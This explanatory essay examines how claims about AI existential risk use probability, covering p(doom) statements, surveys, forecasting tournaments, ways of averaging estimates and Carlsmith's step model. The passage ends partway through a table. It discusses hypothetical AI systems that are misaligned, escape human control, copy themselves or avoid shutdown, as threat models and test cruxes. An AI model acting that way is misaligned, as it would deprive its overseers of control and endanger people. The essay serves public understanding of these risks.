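# Unknown, low or high: how arguments about AI risk handle probability

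## Risk, uncertainty and the three kinds of probability claim

People who work on artificial intelligence have argued for years about whether very capable systems could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. Much of the argument is about p(doom), the informal name for a person's degree of belief that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that "doom" has no fixed meaning. Some people mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Some people think p(doom) is high and others think it is low. Still others say that nobody knows it, though a surprising number of them then give a figure.

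The argument reached the general public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, another leading AI company, and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave in line with human goals, publicly backed Coxon and added that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" above 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces Hubinger's post, in which he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) aligned with human aims. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how AI would kill everyone. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a public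 split between people who saw Hubinger's reply as a communications blunder and people who saw it as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

Two of the critics argued that the probability is unknown. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence that nobody has, and asked AI company staff to warn people without numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, went further and told readers that their incredulity was warranted, because such an extraordinary claim needs equally extraordinary evidence and because software can affect the physical world only as far as people permit. This is an argument for a low probability, and it depends on the point about the physical world, because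 a lack of evidence for 10% is not evidence for 0.1%.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has held two of these positions for well over a year. In an interview reported by Nolan (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, then narrowed it to 10–20%, then called that a "wild guess". In September 2026 he told the BBC both that 10% was "not unreasonable" and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes the two remarks together. In the same interview, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%.

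Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science". In Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026), Hinton replied that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he added that nobody knows how serious the risk is.

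This is not necessarily a contradiction, since a person can report a gut feeling of 10–20% and admit that it has little basis. But the bus comparison depends on the 10% figure. Every bus has some chance of crashing, and people get on because the chance is tiny. If the passenger is told only that there is "a serious risk of unknown size", they have no particular reason to stay off the bus. The remark about 1% has a similar problem, since ruling out 1% requires some knowledge of the probability.

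Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of these dangers, also treats the probability as unknown while making a claim about its size. Scribner quotes him as saying that any guess at p(doom) is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison requires some knowledge of how likely each one is.

### Frequency, credence and expected value

People disagree about AI risk partly because they use the word "probability" in two senses. In the first sense, a probability is how often something happens in a long run of similar cases. The chance of dying in a plane crash is of this kind. Shendruk contrasts it with p(doom), because it is based on more than a century of aviation records and p(doom) has no comparable data. AI has never caused human extinction, and if it had, nobody would be alive to record it.

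On the second meaning, a probability is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Credences don't require a long run of repeated cases, so someone can have one about a single election or a single trial. A person's credences do have to be consistent with each other. Credence in extinction and credence in no extinction must add up to 1, and nobody can coherently think extinction by 2036 is more likely than extinction by 2050. But a set of credences can be consistent and still be wildly wrong.

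Gold says that figures like Hubinger's are subjective credences built mostly from prior beliefs and judgment. Hubinger would probably agree, having written "I personally think", so the fact that the 10% isn't a frequency is no objection to it. Gold's better point is that when a head of alignment science gives a percentage, the audience takes it for an expert measurement. Axios similarly observes that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty" inside a lab, while people outside interpret it as they would an aircraft's failure rate.

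People want the number because of what they can do with it. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a disaster would cost 100 units and a precaution that prevents it entirely costs 5. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 100 × p, where p is the probability of the disaster, so the precaution is worth buying only if p is above 5%. The calculation is easy once someone supplies p, but the dispute about AI risk rests on the older question of whether anyone can.

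### From risk to ignorance

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that risk differs from uncertainty, and he distinguished three kinds of situation. In the first, people can work out a probability by reasoning alone, as with a fair die. In the second, they can estimate it from data, as with the chance that a cancer screening gives a wrong diagnosis. The third has so many unique features that there are no similar cases to count. The first two are risk. Economists now call the third Knightian uncertainty, where people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

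John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes the passage but dates it to 1921, when it comes from a 1937 article. Keynes considered roulette not uncertain in his sense and the weather only moderately so, but of the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, and that they behave as if they had calculated an expected value by adding up the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability. In practice, he thought, they mostly treat the present as a guide to the future, trust current prices or copy everybody else, and he had little respect for these methods. Sunstein's modern example of the first is the belief that AI will do no horrific harm because earlier technologies did none.

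A difference between Knight and Keynes helps in interpreting Hinton. According to a comparison by Gerrard that Sunstein cites, Knight located uncertainty in the probability itself, while Keynes came to locate it in the weight of the argument, meaning how much evidence the judgment rests on. On Keynes's view, a speaker can give a credence of 15% and also admit that almost nothing supports it, because these answer separate questions. On Knight's view, the admission comes close to withdrawing the number.

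Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, lays the cases out on a scale:

- **Risk.** The outcomes and their probabilities are both available, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of death from some activity.
- **Bounded uncertainty.** The probability lies within a known range, and nobody can say more than that. Sunstein's example is a range from 10% to 20%.
- **Pure Knightian uncertainty.** The outcomes have names but there is no range at all. A range from 1% to 99% is already close to this.
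- **Ignorance.** People cannot even say what kinds of harm they face.

The two ranges in this list happen to be the ones Hinton gave in 2025. For the precaution that costs 5 against a loss of 100, a p between 10% and 20% gives an expected loss between 10 and 20, so the precaution is worth taking anywhere in that range. If p lies between 1% and 99%, the expected loss is anything from 1 to 99, which could be below or above the cost, so the calculation gives no answer. When Hinton moves from the wide range to the narrow one, he is therefore making a claim that can settle whether such a precaution is worthwhile. A "wild guess" does not justify that move, because bounded uncertainty in Sunstein's sense requires that somebody know the bounds.

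Many people who think of probability as credence reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. The online essay *Risk and uncertainty* sets out their argument. A sharp divide would require either some probabilities that people know with complete certainty or some about which they know nothing. No probability is known with complete certainty, since even a fair die may have been swapped or its edges may have worn down. There also seem to be no cases of total ignorance. A new virus is a standard example of Knightian uncertainty, yet anyone would think a death toll between zero and one million more likely than one above a trillion, which is more people than exist. The cases therefore differ only in how much people know, and throwing away a poor estimate wastes information. The essay compares this to a pilot with bad eyesight who responds by closing her eyes, an image it takes from the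 philosopher Dominic Roser.

The argument is right about the dividing line, but Sunstein had already conceded that point and describes his scale as a continuum. The remaining dispute is whether a person near the far end of the scale should still settle on a single number and act on it. The virus example doesn't show that they should, because it rules out an absurd range but leaves a very wide one possible. When there is no evidence at all, the essay's fallback is an "uninformative" starting probability, such as treating every possibility as equally likely. But the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. If the list is "extinction" and "no extinction", extinction gets a probability of a half. If the second item is split into permanent loss of control, a lesser disaster and no disaster, extinction gets a quarter, though nobody has learned anything. Sunstein calls the principle essentially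 arbitrary, and Roser rejects it for much the same reason. The political theorist Jon Elster, whom Sunstein also quotes, raises a practical doubt. He says one could get a political scientist to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asks whether anyone would act on it.

### What "unknown", "low" and "high" leave out

The claims "the probability is unknown", "it is low" and "it is high" are incomplete unless they specify an outcome, a deadline and a condition. In the September dispute, people left out or changed all three.

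Probabilities given for other outcomes are sometimes reported as probabilities of extinction. In 2025 Hinton gave a 10–20% chance of AI taking over. By 2026 Constantin and Axios were both reporting 10–20% as his figure for extinction, which is a narrower event, since people might survive a takeover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and then lists Amodei at 10–25% in a table of p(doom) values, although things could go really badly without everybody dying.

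Deadlines can change just as easily when a claim is repeated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, with no number in that sentence. Shendruk gives Hubinger's claim as a greater than 10% chance by 2030, as if Hubinger had used Coxon's deadline. If we assume for simplicity that the risk is the same every year, which it surely isn't, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 4% over the first four. A 10% risk over those four years would instead imply about 23% over the decade, more than double what Hubinger claimed.

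A claim without a deadline is even harder to test. Lemire (2026), in *Fear Is Not an Argument*, calls the statement that AI might soon kill everyone "vague and unfalsifiable", and he is right about that wording. Hubinger's version is less vague because it specifies the event and the date. It is still hard to test, because humanity's survival to 2036 would be compatible with a risk of 10% and, as Harford observes, waiting until the deadline to see whether everyone dies is not a satisfactory method.

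The condition of a probability claim is what the speaker assumes about everything else. Maxwell's article reports Hubinger's 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", a proviso that does not appear in the post it quotes. The proviso makes the figure describe a world that fails to act, whereas Hubinger's own figure is for the world as he expects it to go, including whatever safeguards he thinks people will adopt. Other speakers state a condition themselves. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote that *if* people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. In an old interview quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his probability of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI as "Maybe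 5%, maybe 50%", so his condition also sets when the year begins.

Conditional figures look more alarming than unconditional ones, but both may reflect the same beliefs. Someone might give superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, give extinction a 50% chance if it does, and see no other route to extinction. Their unconditional credence in extinction is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, so they could report either 50% or 10% without changing their mind.

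Even when a claim includes all three details, "low" and "high" can each cover a wide range of probabilities. Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low", which Gaydio quotes beside his 10%. The two are consistent because the first is about existing systems and the second is about their successors. Harford reports a set of AI-generated forecasts that put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, and presents them as not foreseeing humanity's "imminent demise". On that usage, a probability of nearly one in twenty can count as low, while someone else may use the word to mean one in a million. For an event that kills all eight billion people alive, one in twenty comes to 400 million expected deaths and one in a million to 8,000. "High" also varies, from Hubinger's 10% to the 99.99% that Scribner attributes to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

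"Unknown" is the most ambiguous of the three. It can mean that there is no observed frequency to use, which is plainly true of extinction caused by AI, or that the evidence is thin, or that no credence is more reasonable than any other. Gold's call to stop using numbers requires something like the third meaning, but Gold also writes that "of course AI poses serious risks", which is itself a judgment about how likely harm is, made without a number.

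These claims matter more because each is tied to a policy. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the UK Treasury, cited Hubinger's comments when he called for a multinational treaty on AI, and the US senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Shendruk, who thinks the figures worthless, wants attention on harms that have already happened, such as the more than 1,600 cases in a public database of AI incidents. A lack of probabilities can be used to support opposite policies. The US government guidance on regulation that applied until 2023 suggested that an agency short of data might delay its decision until it had more, while warning that delay has drawbacks too. Sunstein describes how the same lack of probabilities can lead a regulator to take strong precautions now by applying maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

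## Published estimates of AI catastrophe and how far apart they are

Researchers have repeatedly asked panels of people how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. The typical answer was about 0.1% in one group and 25% in another. Only part of this gap comes from disagreement about AI, because the organisers asked the groups about different outcomes and recruited very different people.

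### Estimates from 2026

The newest figures come from AI models. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each week, four leading models search the web and submit probabilities with a short rationale. The main forecast is the probability that AI directly causes an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people. On 10 September the median of the four answers was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the range for 2050 as 1.5% to 7.5%.

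The four models' forecasts are not really independent, because OpenAI made two of the models, Anthropic made the other two, and all four can find earlier human forecasts when they search. The figures also need dates, because they may change between runs. A later run might explain why Harford gave the 2050 figure as under 5%, although his 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause is the same as the launch figure.

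Human experts gave lower probabilities. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists selected for their strong records in forecasting short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. The institute asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

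The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the experts' median estimates for two hypothetical scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and the estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

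Two people can therefore give very different estimates even if they agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be. Suppose both accept the 2% estimate for slow progress and the 10% estimate for rapid progress, and ignore anything in between. If one of them thinks rapid progress is 90% likely, their overall probability is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%, or 9.2%. If the other thinks it is 10% likely, theirs is 2.8%.

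Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated how much of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Some experts wrote that AI is becoming so entangled with everything else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve it. Others thought dangers unrelated to AI were substantial on their own.

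The estimates depend at least as much on the size of the disaster as on the speed of progress. The same panel considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, compared with 2% for an event that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date. Superforecasters gave the smaller event 70%, and the public gave it 35%. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protections before one killed a tenth of humanity.

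For another large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in several rounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These probabilities aren't directly comparable with LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, because an outcome could count as catastrophic with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. LEAP's threshold is more than 800 times as many deaths.

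In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed people who were about to attend. The 59 who agreed to share their answers were much more worried, with a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%, with nine people at 70% or above.

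The question, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?", doesn't mention AI, so the 25% is not strictly an estimate of AI risk, though most respondents probably had AI in mind. One wrote that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

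People who think the danger is negligible rarely choose to work on it, so this sample was bound to be worried. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a set of ideas, recommended memos promoting some of those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many guests had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, which may be true but doesn't address how the guests were chosen.

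Some recent surveys of AI researchers are about policy, and their results are hard to convert into probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could favour that with a p(doom) of 2% or 50%, or because of harms unrelated to extinction.

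### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known survey of the field dates from autumn 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. This sample is much broader than the summit's, but people still chose whether to reply. Only 17% of the people the group contacted for a similar survey in 2022 replied, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer.

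AI Impacts gave different people different versions of its question about extinction. The median answer was 5% for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It was 10% in another version, which specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause.

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome cannot be more likely through loss of control than through AI in general. Yet the median answer doubled from 5% to 10% when the question specified loss of control, perhaps because a concrete story is easier to imagine. No individual was inconsistent, because each person saw only one version of the question. In a third version, AI Impacts added a deadline of 100 years, and the median was 5%, the same as with no deadline.

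In another question, respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the last. The median for the worst outcome was again 5%. This format is awkward for people with very low estimates. Someone who thinks extinction has a one in a million chance has to enter 0.0001% in one box and make the others add up to 99.9999%, so many will round to zero or 1%.

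Polls of the general public are also hard to compare. In a 2023 YouGov poll that set no deadline, 44% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. The same year, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about extinction from AI within ten years, and 66% chose "not at all likely". Both results could be accurate, since the questions covered different periods.

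### The 2022 tournament and its follow-up

The Forecasting Research Institute's first big attempt at these questions was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other relevant subjects. They wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could win money for persuading others. The economist Ezra Karger, who led the work, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers asked separately about extinction and about catastrophe, again meaning the death of at least 10% of people within five years.

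For extinction caused by AI, the median superforecaster gave 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The median AI expert gave 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. The experts' estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about 8 times theirs for 2100. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, the superforecasters gave 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction. For catastrophe from all causes by 2100, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives 20% for the median expert and 9% for the median superforecaster.

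Estimates varied far more within each group than the medians did between groups. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero. That ratio depends on two extreme answers, but the range is still wide without them. Combining superforecasters and experts, removing the seven zeros and dropping the top and bottom 5% of answers leaves estimates from about one in a million to 37%. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty.

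Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to how people are asked for them. The institute separately asked members of the public for the total risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but roughly a million times lower when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. The gap shows that respondents did not have a settled number in mind.

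The experts may have been open to the same influence. Their briefing materials listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts' median of 3% is close to that, though they might have given the same answers anyway. Selection is another possible explanation, since 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

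There are reasons to doubt the superforecasters' figures as well. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and that many of his colleagues had dismissed recent AI progress as hype without looking closely. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The superforecasters' estimates also rose more than fourfold when they assumed people would build human-level or economically transformative AI by 2070.

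The superforecasters took the problem seriously despite their low estimates. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Few people changed their minds in the tournament, so the institute tried again on a smaller scale in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI, as described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. People in effective altruism recommended the concerned experts, including staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Both groups were chosen for their disagreement, and neither represents a wider profession.

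This study asked about existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

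Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration, while the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the top cruxes to narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 percentage points. AI's near-term economic effects, though often debated, were not a strong crux.

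The groups were much closer about the distant future. When participants considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including large falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some of the dispute about 2100 is therefore about timing, though it is hard to tell how much because the thousand-year question changed both the deadline and the outcome.

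The relative gap between the groups was smaller when only the outcome changed. For the death of more than 60% of humans within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median forecast was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, or 32 times as high, compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe. Many of the sceptics also regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high.

Some forecasters with strong records give high estimates. Samotsvety Forecasting, a team that recruits people with very good records, published its figures in 2022. Its 11 forecasters gave a combined 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, assuming someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what humans can) by 2070. Individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%. The combined figure was 23% among the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before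 they joined.

### Individuals at the extremes

Some individuals' estimates are well outside the range of these medians. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is the best-known high figure, and Scribner also lists Elon Musk at around 20%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

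Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would have around a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction within 300 years. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, so a list could truthfully put Shlegeris at 35% for takeover or 9% for extinction. Lists often misstate what an estimate measures. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute, like Shendruk, wrongly treats Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction.

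At the other end, the philosopher David Thorstad, when pressed for a number in 2021, put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, were incredulous. Yet his estimate would not have been among the lowest tenth of superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament. LeCun has said that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid, which would put it below about one in a million this century. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods, calls extinction "pretty unlikely" but thinks the chance of AI causing a disaster as large as Covid is fairly high.

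Sceptics give exact numbers less often than worried people do, partly because many sceptics think such numbers are meaningless. A list of public p(doom) figures will therefore make the average view look more pessimistic than it is. Nobody seems to have surveyed the sceptics as a group, so the size of this effect is unclear.

### Which figures can be compared

The table puts the main exercises together, with the outcome that each one defined.

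| Exercise | Who answered | Outcome defined | Deadline or condition | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, September 2026 | 4 AI models | AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2100 | 12.3% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 5% (2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid) |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | By 2100 | 25% |
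| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | No deadline | 5% (10% if the cause is loss of control) |
| Follow-up project, April–May 2023 | 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts | Extinction or near-permanent collapse from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters and AI experts | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% and 3% |
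| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 11 forecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI | If AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% |

The safest comparisons are between groups that answered the same question at the same time. One such comparison shows that AI experts were more worried than superforecasters in 2022. AIRO, LEAP and the last tournament row cover almost the same outcome and deadline. Their estimates, from oldest to newest, are 2.13% from superforecasters, 5% from AI experts and 12.3% from AI models. The whole increase could be due to who was answering rather than to rising concern over time.

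The summit and AI Impacts rows have similar wording, and part of the difference between 25% and 5% is surely real. But the summit question covered every cause, and AI Impacts set no deadline. Neither row is comparable to LEAP's, because humanity permanently losing control of its future and a tenth of the population dying could each happen without the other.

Samotsvety's 38% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, so it must be multiplied by the probability of that arrival before it can be compared with the other estimates. The group gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100, so its figure for 2070 should be somewhere between these. Multiplying each by 38% gives roughly 12% to 28% for a catastrophe that follows AGI by 2070. That is still well above the superforecasters' estimate in the tournament, but close to the concerned experts' estimate in 2023.

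### Disagreement is not the same as uncertainty

The spread of answers in a survey doesn't measure how uncertain the probability is. The middle half of the summit answers ran from 14% to 50%, but nobody there necessarily believed the probability lay in that range. Each person gave a single number, and some may have been quite sure of it. The range also isn't bounded uncertainty in Sunstein's sense, because the right answer could lie outside it.

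Agreement among experts doesn't necessarily mean that the probability is well known. If every expert on a panel answered 5%, each might still admit that 0.5% or 30% would have been just as reasonable. They might also have agreed only because they had all read the same earlier estimate.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive show that one person's uncertainty can be much wider than the disagreement between many people's best guesses. The summit organisers asked each attendee for the year by which AGI was 50% likely, and all 59 answers were between 2027 and 2045, a span of 18 years. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 but did not reach 90% until 2195, a span of 168 years. Some of the difference arises because superintelligence is a more demanding milestone than AGI.

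## How the method of summarising estimates changes the figure

Suppose three forecasters put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, 1% and 30%. A journalist who wants one number could truthfully report the mean, which is about 10%, the median, which is 1%, or the geometric mean of the odds, which converts to a probability of about 0.75%.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by the number of forecasters:

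(0.01% + 1% + 30%) / 3 ≈ 10.3%

The median is the middle estimate when they are in order, here 1%. The geometric mean of odds takes a little longer. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, o = p / (1 − p), so 30% becomes 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. To pool n forecasts, multiply their odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

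O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

The three forecasters' odds are about 0.0001, 0.0101 and 0.4286. The cube root of their product is about 0.0076, which is a probability of 0.75%.

The choice of summary method can change a decision. In the earlier example, a precaution is worth buying only if the probability is above 5%. The arithmetic mean is above that threshold, but the median and the geometric mean are not. When every estimate is below 50%, the geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean.

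### Which average to use

The arithmetic mean makes most sense if one forecaster is right and nobody can tell which. Each of the three then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the overall probability is a third of the sum of their estimates, or 10.3%. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean on this ground and shows that the geometric mean of odds can break the rules of probability. Its example has three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and three experts who each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is 97.5% rather than 100%. A reader suggested scaling the figures up to 100%. The reply was that the probability of one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

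Other readers preferred the geometric mean because it tends to be more accurate in practice. On Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, both it and the median have been more accurate than the arithmetic mean on yes-or-no questions. One reader also simulated forecasters who look at the same developing evidence at different times. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so a formula that gives extreme answers more influence helps. This is decent evidence for ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody can yet check whether it applies to extinction by 2100.

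That extra influence has no limit. If the most sceptical of the three forecasters says one in a billion instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean falls from 0.75% to about 0.016%, while the arithmetic mean stays at 10.3%. A single answer of zero, like the seven given in the 2022 tournament, makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are.

Whether an extreme answer deserves so much influence depends on the evidence behind it, as two examples from the essay's readers show. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The geometric mean, one in 20 million, is much more sensible than the arithmetic mean, which is about 1%. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people see a long sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has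 looked it up, found it in every known variant of the Covid virus, and says one in ten. The estimates are the same as in the lottery example, but here the arithmetic mean is much closer to the truth.

The correct pooled probability sometimes lies outside the range of the individual estimates. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, collect separate evidence, and each arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence cuts the odds to a third of their starting value, so together the evidence cuts them to a ninth, and the pooled probability should be 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, it should be 50%. Someone who sees only the two final estimates cannot tell which case applies.

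Large surveys have good reason to report the median, because one person's careless or joking answer can't move it far. But the median also doesn't show how worried the most worried people are. If the forecaster at 30% moved to 99%, the median of the three would still be 1%. In the 2026 summit survey, a group of very high answers pulled the mean well above the median.

### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

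Many people estimate the risk by breaking it into steps. Someone builds powerful AI, the AI is misaligned (it pursues goals that its makers did not intend), it escapes human control, and catastrophe follows. The probability of the whole chain is

P(built) × P(misaligned, if built) × P(escapes, if built and misaligned) × P(catastrophe, if all of these happen)

Multiplying 80%, 50%, 40% and 50% gives 8%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this multiplication does not require the steps to be independent. Each probability already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. However, people have to make that assumption properly when they choose the numbers.

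Carlsmith (2021) presented the best-known model of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while working at Open Philanthropy. The model has six steps, all with a deadline of 2070.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
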